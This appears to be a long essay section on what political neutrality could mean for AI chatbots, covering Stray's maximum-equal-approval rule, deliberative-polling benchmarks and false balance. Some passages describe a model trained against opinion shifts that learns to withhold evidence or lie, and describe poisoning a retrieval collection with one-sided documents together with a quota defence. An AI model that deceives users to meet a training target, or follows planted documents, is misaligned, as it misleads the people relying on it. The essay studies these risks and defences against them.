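For questions of value, the steelman duty is the best of the three, because the people who hold a view can tell when somebody has left out its central reason. The evidence for it is indirect, since none of the experiments above had a single model state both cases to their holders' satisfaction and then measured readers' views. The duty should also require the speaker to apply the same criticisms to both sides and not to follow the steelman with a refutation that the other side has no chance to answer. On factual questions, steelmanning can make a poorly supported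 position look like a serious rival to a well-supported one.

When the stakes justify the expense, using a second model to find what the first left out is more likely to work than requiring the first to disclose its own omissions. Ideally, the second model would come from a different developer, so that one developer's interest in withholding information doesn't affect both.

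## What neutrality could mean for an AI system

People use "neutrality" for at least three things, so a chatbot's duty to stay neutral may not be simpler than a duty to argue the other side's case, even though it seems to require only keeping out of the dispute. Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any side. Neutrality of effect means not moving people towards any side. Neutrality of representation means describing each side's position in a way that its holders accept as fair.

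One answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a chatbot reports all ten painkiller trials from the earlier example because its developer wants patients to know the evidence. Its aim is neutral, but its effect is to move a reader from even odds to 98%. Whether it represents the drug's critics fairly depends on how it handles their objections, and the critics are the natural people to judge that.

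Philosophers had already drawn similar distinctions for governments. The essay *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes between limits on a state's aims, limits on the reasons it may give for a law, and "consequential neutrality", which concerns the law's effects. John Rawls described a neutrality of aim, under which the state does nothing intended to promote one view of life over another.

OpenAI's rule against steering users in pursuit of its own agenda also requires neutrality of aim. Such a rule covers deliberate slant but not accidental slant, and outsiders can rarely tell what a developer intended. Judging neutrality by effects is an appealing alternative because researchers can measure them.

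### Raz on helping and not helping

The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), took neutrality between two parties to mean helping or hindering them equally. This is stricter than Rawls's version, and Raz thought that governments could not achieve it between rival ideas of a good life. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, sets out the core of Raz's argument, which is that both helping and not helping can be either neutral or non-neutral.

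A voter might ask a chatbot about an election between a famous incumbent and an unknown challenger. If the chatbot declines to answer, the incumbent keeps the advantage of being famous. If it gives each candidate a paragraph, the challenger gains far more than the incumbent. Either response could be called neutral, the first because it leaves the candidates' chances as they were, and the second because it treats the candidates alike.

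Wojciech Sadurski, one of Raz's critics, proposed settling such cases by asking what the parties could rationally expect. Iwasa answers that we cannot always identify the neutral action from expectations. The election case supports him, because a voter could just as reasonably expect a chatbot to describe the candidates as to stay out of elections.

Raz was writing about states, and he didn't regret the result. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz believed a state should promote the good of its subjects. Someone who accepts Raz's argument about what neutrality is can still want neutral chatbots, since a company that sells answers has no obvious mandate to improve its customers' politics.

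### A model that never changed anyone's mind

Suppose a developer set the baseline problem aside and trained a chatbot to have no effect on opinion. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes how this could work. The developer would measure people's voting intentions before and after they talked to the model, treat any shift as an error, and adjust the model until the shifts disappeared. Companies already train models on human ratings in much the same way.

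Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, thinks that penalising an AI system during training whenever people change their minds, even for good reasons, would make it try to stop them from doing so. It might argue against them, hide crucial information or lie.

In the painkiller example, the ten trials strongly favour the drug, so a chatbot that must leave a patient at 50% has to withhold most of the evidence. It could refuse to discuss the drug, or it could describe two good trials and two bad ones and omit the other six, which would leave the odds where they started. The rule would reward this second answer, even though it is a case of the selective steering the rule is meant to prevent. Every statement in the answer is true, but the trials were chosen to keep the patient's existing opinion unchanged.

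A softer rule would let people change their minds as long as the changes cancelled out across all users. It fails for the same reason. When the evidence favours one side, honest answers move most people in the same direction, and the developer could make the changes cancel out only by misleading some of them.

Stray compares the problem to one that Dario Amodei and colleagues described for robots in 2016. A robot penalised for any change to its surroundings will avoid making changes itself and also resist changes that other people make. How far the comparison holds depends on how the developer measures changes in people's opinions. If the baseline is what people thought before the conversation, the model has an incentive to counter outside influences too, but using a control group who never used the chatbot removes that incentive. Under either measurement, the model still has an incentive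 to withhold strong arguments, which is enough to rule out neutrality of effect as a general rule.

A shift in opinion is therefore not by itself proof of bias. Stray discusses an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which conversations with several language models raised people's stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. The researchers hadn't told the models to persuade anyone, but they had told them to include their "own subjective thoughts", which isn't an instruction to be neutral. Stray considers the shift acceptable if better arguments caused it and unacceptable if omissions did, but we can't tell which from its size.

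### Eight approximations

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that any stance on a political topic takes some position, and that the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* makes the same point about neutrality based on equality or autonomy, which can't be neutral about those values. The paper also argues that the midpoint between left and right isn't neutral, because moderates hold political views too, and that silence helps whichever side is already stronger. It adds that nobody can fully verify a developer's intentions or foresee an answer's consequences. Its technical reasons are that models learn from slanted text and from human raters with opinions, and that their output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give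 a biased answer.

These reasons differ in strength. Slanted training text is a practical problem that better methods could reduce. Uncertainty about consequences makes neutrality hard to check, but experiments like those described earlier measure shifts in opinion. The point about values is the strongest, though it is a problem only for people who want neutrality to be free of values. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower neutrality, which restricts how people justify political principles, may be possible for anyone who accepts the values behind it.

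They propose eight approximations, at the level of the single answer, the whole system and the market.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | The user learns nothing, even when the question is about their own rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | Offering related information without answering | Users may be confused or frustrated |
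| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, disputes over what is reasonable, and weak views that look as credible as strong ones |
| Answer | Output transparency | Giving a slanted answer with a label that says so | The slanted content still reaches the user |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating different users and comparable topics alike | No tailoring to the user |
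| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Users hear less from the other side |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's leanings and their likely sources | People can be swayed by a bias they know about |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different biases | Contradictory answers, overload, and room for systems that spread misinformation |

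Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five. Uniform neutrality falls short only on control, but a system that treats everyone alike could still give them all the same slanted answer.

An AI system that avoids giving opinions may still not be neutral. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools, a chatbot might reply that the current share is 30%, and the user could take that fact as an endorsement of the figure. A model that declines only one side's requests is also biased overall, even though no single refusal favours anyone.

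Reflective neutrality, in which a chatbot agrees with each user, is the furthest from the ordinary meaning of "neutrality". The chatbot treats its users alike, but it does nothing to remedy selective steering because each user still gets a one-sided answer.

The market approach requires systems with different leanings, but Fisher and colleagues observed in 2025 that most models leaned the same way. It also requires users to know which way each system leans, so the researchers suggest a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels, that would break down a system's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social policy.

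They also tested models that newer ones have since replaced. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer without balancing, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. The classification is rough, since another model did it and human checkers agreed with 75% of a sample. Still, the results suggest that a system trained to be balanced may keep presenting several viewpoints on questions that its designers think need no balancing.

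Fisher and colleagues quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", whereas Iwasa reads Raz as denying that the state can even approximate neutrality. The two can be reconciled, because once someone has fixed a baseline, such as equal space or unchanged opinions, an answer can be nearer to it or further away. Raz's difficulty was with choosing the baseline, and each of the eight approximations uses a different one. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the framework, calls for research on which approximations users value.

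### Maximum equal approval

Stray's own proposal starts from neutrality of representation, as judged by the people on each side. He takes the idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, where the test is whether editors can write an article so that all the major participants in a dispute will "agree that their views are presented accurately and as completely as the context permits". The participants can still disagree with each other. Another part of the policy, called due weight, governs how much space each view gets.

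Stray turns this into a procedure, which he calls maximum equal approval:

1. Identify the main sides of the dispute.
2. Write many possible answers.
3. Show each answer to people on every side and ask them a survey question. Stray (2025), in *Politically Neutral AI*, a research proposal, words it as whether they agree that "this answer includes a fair representation of your view".
4. Calculate what percentage of each side agrees.
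5. Among the answers that every side approves at the same rate, choose the one with the highest rate.

Stray would ask people whether the answer represents them fairly among others, not whether they would have written it themselves. This is close to Caplan's test, but with a survey instead of the panel.

Suppose three answers about assisted dying get these results:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average |
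|---|---|---|---|
| A long case for legalisation, with one line on objections | 85% | 25% | 55% |
| Both cases, in terms their holders recognise | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| A vague paragraph saying that people disagree | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The rule selects the second answer. Averaging the two sides' reactions would not distinguish it from the first answer, where the supporters' enthusiasm makes up for the opponents' annoyance. The third answer leaves both sides equally dissatisfied, so a test of equality alone could not tell it apart from the second.

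Real surveys almost never produce exact ties, so Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the rule more carefully in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard any answer if another answer gets higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The rule then picks the one of these with the smallest imbalance, measured for example by |*s*₁ − *s*₂|, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores.

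In theory, the choice of measure makes no difference if small edits to an answer can shift approval smoothly, because the frontier then crosses the line of equal approval at one point, and every sensible measure selects that point. The choice can matter when there are only a handful of answers. For example, one answer might score 70 with one side and 52 with the other, while a second scores 51 and 53. A rule that minimises the difference would select the second, even though it scores 19 points lower with one side and only one point higher with the other. A rule that maximises the lower score would select the first, which seems more sensible. Stray and colleagues found that the measures mostly agreed on their data.

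### What 7,434 Americans approved of

For the first large test, Stray and colleagues chose 20 American policy disputes, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 200 questions from Reddit, some neutral and some angry, and produced eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of five companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: a case for the policy, a case against it, and a balanced answer with one short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four of the disputes, read one answer on each and rated it.

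Ratings ran from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. The one-sided answers averaged about 0.75 among people on the side they favoured and just under 0.5 among those on the other. The balanced answer averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side, and it was the maximum-equal-approval answer on 60% of the issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

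This is encouraging, but "approval" slightly overstates it. On this scale, 0.50 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing, so a score of 0.60 is closer to neutral than to agreement. The balanced answers were also only the best of eight, and someone might write better ones.

The main results use a different question from Stray's original one. Participants rated the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is fairly close to asking whether this is the text they want. They also rated other statements, including "This AI response includes my view" and "This AI response is fair". The researchers report that the ratings were correlated and gave similar results overall.

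People's approval was about 8% lower on average when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, and conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower. Their ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most, so partisans thought an answer that argued only their own side was about as fair as one that argued both. Readers are poor judges of a selection that favours them, and the rule works only because it also depends on the other side's judgement.

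Some readers reject the whole exercise. One participant responded to a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

Maximum equal approval also differs from asking users which way an answer leans, as researchers did in the study that Harrison (2025) reports. A refusal, for example, might lean neither way but win nobody's approval. But approval ratings do not measure an answer's effect on beliefs. The participants in this test did not report their positions again after reading, so we do not know whether the balanced answers steered them less than the one-sided ones did.

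### When the accurate answer is less popular

Suppose the painkiller has become a political cause, with supporters and opponents. An accurate answer reports that eight of ten trials went well and concludes that the drug probably works. Suppose 70% of supporters and 30% of opponents think this answer represents their view fairly. A hedged answer says that results have been mixed and experts disagree, and 45% of each side approves of it.

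Neither answer scores higher than the other with both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the rule selects the hedged one. Choosing the answer whose lower score from the two sides is highest gives the same result. A patient who reads the hedged answer still puts the probability near 50%, far below what the trials support.

Stray replies that the rule is for controversial questions, and that a chatbot should give the consensus answer when there is no real debate. He and his colleagues tested only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They add that most live controversies mix facts with values, and that many apparent disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust. These replies narrow the problem, but a drug or vaccine that works can still have many vocal opponents.

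They also expect people to punish misleading answers. If supporters of the drug know about the eight good trials, they will not approve of an answer that plays them down. In the example, supporters' approval has already fallen from 70% to 45% for this reason, and the hedged answer still wins. Their disapproval helps only if there is a third answer that is both accurate and acceptable to opponents.

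Such an answer may well exist. It could report the ten trials, say that the drug probably works, and explain fairly why opponents distrust the companies that ran the trials. Stray's question is whether an answer represents a view fairly, not whether it agrees with that view, so 50% of each side might approve. The rule would then select an accurate answer over the hedged one. This depends on people separating fair treatment from agreement, and the fairness ratings above give some reason to doubt that they can.

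Stray is also concerned about trust. He thinks neutrality exists to give opposing sides a source they can share, and an accurate answer does little good to people who won't believe it. In the 2026 study, approval was associated with trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. But a patient gains little from trusting a chatbot that misreports the evidence.

Stray thinks the way a chatbot discusses the flat earth should depend on the context. It need not hedge every mention of the planet's shape, which would be tiresome. If the user believes the earth is flat, the chatbot should include the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth prove more convincing. If a serious policy debate came to depend on the earth's shape, perhaps even people who know it is round should hear the arguments for both views.

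The 2025 research proposal included tests on factual questions with a strong consensus, and tests of whether answers move people towards better-supported views. Stray and colleagues have so far reported only on value questions, and they leave the hope that equal approval promotes true beliefs for future research. Until someone runs those tests, it would be safer to screen answers for accuracy first and then use approval to choose among those that pass. But somebody would then have to judge accuracy, which the survey was supposed to make unnecessary.

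### Who counts as a side

Someone must list the sides before the procedure can begin. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have serious consequences for many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit.

Stray and colleagues later suggest a mathematical method, which involves choosing a number of sides, *k*, and sorting a population of *n* people by their opinions so that every like-minded group with at least *n*/*k* members is guaranteed representation. The threshold is 25% of the population with four sides and 10% with ten. The method replaces an argument about which views deserve a hearing with one about *k*, which is easier to state. It also leaves open which population to count, since a view of assisted dying that is marginal in the Netherlands might be a majority view in Poland.

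The method counts the people who hold a position, regardless of the quality of their arguments, so it easily includes popular mistakes and can miss a position that nearly all specialists hold but few others have heard of.

Once a side is on the list, the rule gives it equal weight whatever its size, so a group with a tenth of the population counts as much as one with nine tenths. Stray and colleagues answer the objection that formal equality favours the powerful by arguing that this protects minorities. They add that the two sides often disagree about which of them has the power. But equal weight can greatly reduce the larger group's approval when the smaller group dislikes almost every answer. Suppose 85% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller approve of one answer, while 22% of each approve of another. The second answer is on the frontier and has equal approval from both groups, so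 the rule selects it. Approval is then 63 points lower in the larger group than it would have been with the first answer, and two points higher in the smaller group.

People can also cheat. Stray warns that someone might plant text in a model's training data to make a position look far more common than it is, so that it counts as one of the sides. Members of a real side could also pull the result towards their own position by disapproving of every answer that did not favour them. This would be difficult in a survey of randomly chosen people, and easier if a company relied on feedback from volunteers.

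Nobody can survey the public about every question a chatbot receives, so a working system would use a model to predict each side's verdict. If the model predicted wrongly, the system would misjudge what is neutral. Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, also worries that people with access to developers and training data could tilt the defaults. She wants human oversight and a way for users to challenge answers. To neutrality she prefers the peacebuilders' ideal of "multi-partiality", which means engaging fairly with all sides without treating them as morally equivalent. Stray endorses that ideal too, so they disagree mostly about the word "neutrality".

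### Partisans who see bias everywhere

Even an honest survey is subject to the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see fair coverage as biased against them. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports on a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other.

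Stray accepts that on the most bitterly disputed subjects the best available answer might satisfy only 20% of each side. The rule still works when scores are low, because it depends only on which answer scores highest. If both sides mark every answer down by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

The rule can reward one side for being more suspicious of chatbots than the other. If many people on the second side distrust anything a chatbot writes, a fair answer might score 60% with the first side and 45% with the second. An answer slanted towards the second side might score 50% with both, and the rule would select it.

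In the 2026 study, this happened less than one might have feared. The balanced answers gave both sides the same amount of space, and the average gap between the two sides' scores was only 0.01. But the participants were paid online volunteers who read a short answer to a stranger's question, and people may be more sensitive about answers to their own questions.

### Deliberative polling as a standard

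The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to study an issue. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same poll again.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging AI influence against the results of informed, balanced discussion. If a chatbot changes people's views roughly as such discussion does, its influence is presumably acceptable. If it changes them very differently, someone should investigate. This standard concerns effects, but it avoids the trap of non-persuasion because it doesn't set the right amount of change at zero. In the painkiller dispute, citizens who studied all ten trials would presumably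 become much more confident in the drug, so a hedged answer that left users at 50% confidence would fail the standard.

In an experiment presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Hewitt and colleagues used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals, listed in a supplement to *DeliberationBench*, range from paying every adult $1,000 a month to making chatbots "predictable and inoffensive by default". The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, asked for their views on a group of related proposals, and assigned each person one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone then gave their views again.

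About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The proposals that gained support after these conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support in the deliberative polls, and this association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot does not explain it. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

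Discussion in the original polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but talking to a chatbot left it almost unchanged (+0.03, not statistically significant). Participants' opinions also became slightly more spread out after the chatbot conversations, although the difference from the travel group narrowly missed significance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents would, but did not test this.

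An association across many proposals is also a loose test. A model could follow the general pattern and still move people in the wrong direction on one proposal, or move them twice as far as discussion does on all of them. A developer with a single issue to promote could probably hide the model's influence on that issue among 65 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues recommend looking closely at large differences on individual questions, especially where they would benefit the company that made the model.

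The researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls, because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than the organisers did. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant information had changed within a few years. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 deliberative polls, but they cover only a tiny part of the range of questions that people ask chatbots.

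The polls also rely on a selection, because experts decide which facts and arguments go into the briefing materials before the citizens meet. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no one can make that choice from a "view from nowhere", so a slant in the briefing would become part of the standard for judging whether others are slanted.

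## False balance between unequal bodies of evidence

The experts who write briefing materials for a deliberative poll must decide how much space to give each position. Equal space is sensible when the positions have about the same support. Otherwise, it tends to produce false balance, a presentation that makes unequally supported positions look equally supported.

Equal balance gives each side the same space or the same number of arguments, while proportional balance gives each side space according to its support in the evidence or among experts. Equal balance does not have to mislead, because an answer can give two sides a paragraph each and add that nearly all the evidence favours one of them. Several researchers have tested whether readers take in that kind of remark.

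### Two and two, or four and one

Take the painkiller again, with eight good trials that each double the odds and two bad ones that each halve them. A patient who starts at even odds and takes the answer at face value ends up here:

| What the answer includes | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two good trials and two bad (equal balance) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Four good trials and one bad (proportional balance) | 8 to 1 | 89% |
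| All ten trials | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Equal balance leaves the patient's estimate 48 percentage points too low. Even a patient who knows that the chatbot always shows two results from each side when it can would do no better. Ten trials are equally likely to include at least two results on each side whether or not the drug works, so seeing two of each is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 50%.

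Proportional balance does much better but still falls nine points short. The odds depend on the difference between the number of findings for and against, while a proportional sample preserves only their ratio. If *n* findings bear on a claim and a share *p* of them support it, even odds become

2^(*n*(2*p* − 1)) to 1

With *p* at 80%, five findings give odds of 8 to 1, ten give 64 to 1, and twenty give 4,096 to 1. An answer that cites four favorable trials and one unfavorable trial looks the same whether it represents ten trials or twenty. A short proportional sample therefore understates the full evidence by more when that evidence is stronger.

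A patient who knew that the five trials were a proportional sample of ten could work back to about eight and two, and reach 98%. Few patients know this, but a chatbot can simply tell them that eight of ten trials went well. (Counting trials is only one way to count evidence, and another count could give other proportions.)

Someone also has to decide what the space should be proportional to. If eight of ten trials favour the drug, dividing the space by trial results gives its critics a fifth of the answer. But odds of 64 to 1 would convince almost any expert who read all ten trials, so a poll of experts might find 97% in favour. Dividing the space by expert opinion would then give the critics about one line in thirty. Expert agreement measures how many experts the evidence has persuaded, so it can approach 100% even when a fair number of individual findings point the other way.

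### Balance in the newspapers

Climate change is the best-known case. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was natural. Another 35% covered both views but stressed the human contribution. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% presented only doubts about it.

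Some of that balance may not have been false when journalists wrote it. In 1990 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, thought that natural variability could explain the warming so far. By 2001 it had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. The right weight for each view changed during the period the Boykoffs studied, so any fixed division of space between the views would have been wrong at either the start or the end of that period.

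Newspaper coverage of climate change has since become more accurate. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) looked at 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries, and found that about 90% represented the human cause of climate change accurately.

Those studies measured what newspapers printed but didn't test what readers concluded from it. In 2013, Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke tested how balanced coverage affects readers, using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned people to read an article with claims on both sides, one with claims on only one side, or one on an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided.

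*The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* argues that when a subject needs specialist knowledge, a news report may be the only evidence a lay reader has about which side the specialists favour. A reader who sees two sides treated alike can therefore read carefully, reason well and still reach a false conclusion. The essay also argues that news organisations deserve blame, because the inference is predictable from how people normally interpret what others choose to tell them.

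### Telling readers where the weight lies

In 2005, the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed that reporters avoid false balance by telling the audience where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies, while still describing both positions. The BBC Trust and the American broadcaster NPR later gave journalists similar advice. The patient who read about four good trials and one bad one lacked this kind of weight-of-evidence statement.

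Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the remedy under unusually favourable conditions, by giving everyone exact figures. In one experiment, 402 Americans each saw how a panel of economists had divided over a statement. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed.

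The comments led people to perceive less agreement among the economists on the two issues where the panel was nearly unanimous, but made little difference on the two where it was split. People who read the comments were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough on the near-unanimous issues to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

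One question asked participants to estimate the chance that two randomly chosen members of the panel would share an opinion. It had a correct answer, which for the carbon tax is about 87%. Reading two comments doesn't change that answer, but participants who read them distinguished less sharply between the agreed issues and the disputed ones.

Koehler also asked people to estimate films' overall scores, out of 100, from counts of positive, mixed and negative reviews. In one experiment, people who saw only the counts gave acclaimed films an average estimate of 90.0, while those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews gave them 88.4. When Koehler had participants rate each excerpt to ensure they read it, the averages were 88.9 with counts alone and 84.0 with excerpts added. The distortion is modest but seems to grow as people pay more attention to the excerpts, and chatbot users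 probably pay more attention to arguments than to a table of percentages.

These experiments used films and technical economics, on which few people have strong opinions. Imundo and Rapp (2021) instead ran three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view accompanied it, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise.

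Northwestern University (2022) reports that reminding participants of the consensus reduced the weight they gave to people who deny climate change. Rapp's explanation is that readers use the consensus view once someone reminds them of it. This is compatible with Koehler's result, since a statement of the consensus can reduce the damage from false balance without removing it.

Teaching people what experts think may not correct their own beliefs. Rode and colleagues (2021), summarising earlier work on climate change, note that messages about the scientific consensus usually raise people's estimates of it but have less consistent effects on belief in global warming and support for action.

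How a speaker conveys the weights matters as well. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed German students a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, while others had five advocates and one opponent, which is much closer to proportional balance. Across three experiments with 887 participants, the opponents damaged people's attitudes to vaccination and their willingness to be vaccinated, and Schmid and colleagues found no evidence that having five advocates against one opponent reduced the damage.

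Over 80% of participants in the second and third experiments could recall how many advocates took part. But five advocates made no more arguments than three did. In the third experiment, where all of them spoke, the researchers divided the same script among them. An AI answer that cites five sources for one view and one for the other may fail in the same way if the extra sources add nothing a reader can use.

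Explaining false balance to participants before the discussion reduced the damage only slightly, and in the third experiment it had no significant effect on general attitudes. A good rebuttal from an advocate helped more. As with Orchinik and Rand's warning about AI persuasion, it is unknown whether the explanation would also make people discount a discussion in which balance was justified.

### A quota of two, two and one

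Many chatbots search a collection of documents and write their answer from what they find. A balance rule can apply to those documents instead of the answer. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested such a rule on 210 questions about 42 contested topics, including whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription.

The researchers added factual but one-sided documents to the collection, a form of selective steering that misleads the chatbot before it misleads users. A separate model then labelled each answer as supporting the proposal (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels over all the questions to get a score.

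The defence has four steps:

1. A small language model labels the 20 documents that best match the question as supporting, opposing or neutral.
2. The system keeps the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
3. If it cannot fill one of these places, it searches as far as the fiftieth document, and then fills any remaining gap with the next-best match of any kind.
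4. An extra instruction tells the chatbot that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly.

At the highest dose, the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the for-and-against documents on a topic. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored as follows:

| Defence | Added documents support the proposal | Added documents oppose it |
|---|---|---|
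| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Quota only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota and instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Most of the effect came from the quota. An instruction to be even-handed can't supply arguments that the documents leave out, which is a reason to doubt balance rules that consist only of that instruction.

Yang and colleagues tried four doses in each direction. The full defence moved the score towards zero by 0.106 to 0.350, though the reductions at the two smallest doses, 0.106 and 0.111, could be due to chance. Four models from other companies were tested only at the highest dose. Their scores also shifted with the added documents, and the defence moved all of them back towards zero.

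The defence seems useful even when nobody has tampered with the collection. In a blind comparison, GPT-5.4 rated the answers' coverage of relevant arguments at 4.5 out of 5 with the defence and 4.0 without it. Its accuracy ratings hardly differed.

The balance depends on the labels being correct, though. For a question about electronic voting machines, the system picked two documents that defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the labelling model mistook those attacks for opposition to the machines. The chatbot therefore received four supporting documents, one neutral one and no opposing ones, although the system had recorded two of each.

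### What a score of zero assumes

A score of zero means that supporting and opposing answers cancel out across the 210 questions. Every answer could be neutral, or 105 could argue only for a proposal and 105 only against one, which would be a poor result for everyone who asked. Yang and colleagues point out that the score describes a set of answers and cannot be used to judge a single one.

Zero is the right target only if the better arguments favour "yes" as often as "no". Suppose they favour "yes" on 126 of the questions and "no" on the other 84. A chatbot that followed the better arguments every time would score +0.20, and it could reach zero only by making some of its answers worse. The score also depends on how the questions are worded. If the birth-control question instead asked whether shops should require a prescription, the same opinion would count in the opposite direction.

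In this experiment, the assumption did little harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043 before anyone added documents, so returning to zero was almost the same as returning to normal. For another set of questions, the score on an untampered collection would be a safer target, although it would include any slant the model and the collection already had.

Yang and colleagues designed the quota for questions on which evidence supports more than one position, and did not test it on settled ones. Suppose a patient asks about a painkiller that nearly everyone agrees works. Of the 50 best-matching documents, 47 support the drug, one is neutral, and two, ranked 31st and 44th, oppose it. Without the quota, the chatbot would read five of the best matches, including neither opposing document. With the quota, the system searches past the top 20 until it finds both, and gives them two of the five places. If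 each document carries the weight of one trial, the patient ends up 50% confident that the drug works.

The instruction in step 4 might help, because it requires a balanced answer only if the question is genuinely contested. But the standard prompt begins by describing the question as contested. It also limits the chatbot to the documents supplied and forbids calling them insufficient. A model that followed the prompt could hardly tell the patient that the dispute was over.

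Yang and colleagues' quota resists a flood of one-sided documents because it ignores how many there are. Making the quota proportional to the number of documents on each side, to avoid false balance, would remove this protection. The weight given to each side therefore has to come from outside the documents the search finds, for instance from a systematic review. Before using an equal quota, the system also has to establish that the question is open.

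### False balance in chatbots' own answers

There is less evidence that chatbots produce false balance without such a rule. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied how much scepticism the user expressed. In 135,000 responses, Cheon found no shift towards presenting "both sides" to sceptical users, which sycophancy might have produced. On climate, the clearest change was in the opposite direction, with Llama 3.1 using about three times as much language asserting the consensus with strongly sceptical users as with neutral ones.

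The worrying exception is that Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker as the users repeating those myths became more sceptical. In longer conversations about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly by the fifth turn but asserted basic facts less firmly, though this result comes from a modest number of questions. Cheon mainly counted characteristic phrases, so the study could have missed evasive answers that used other wording. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones most people use.

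Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each prompt gave the user's opinion and then asked a yes-or-no question. The models rarely avoided choosing a side, with rates between 0 and 0.11. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversation, because the prompts demanded a yes or a no. In Fisher and colleagues' tests, an older Claude model that could answer freely gave balanced answers much more often.

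Adas and colleagues classify the human causes of climate change as an "opinion-based" topic, alongside abortion, but Cheon treats the same question as settled science. A hedged answer about the causes of global warming would therefore count as reasonable balance in the first study and as a failure in the second.

### When is a question open?

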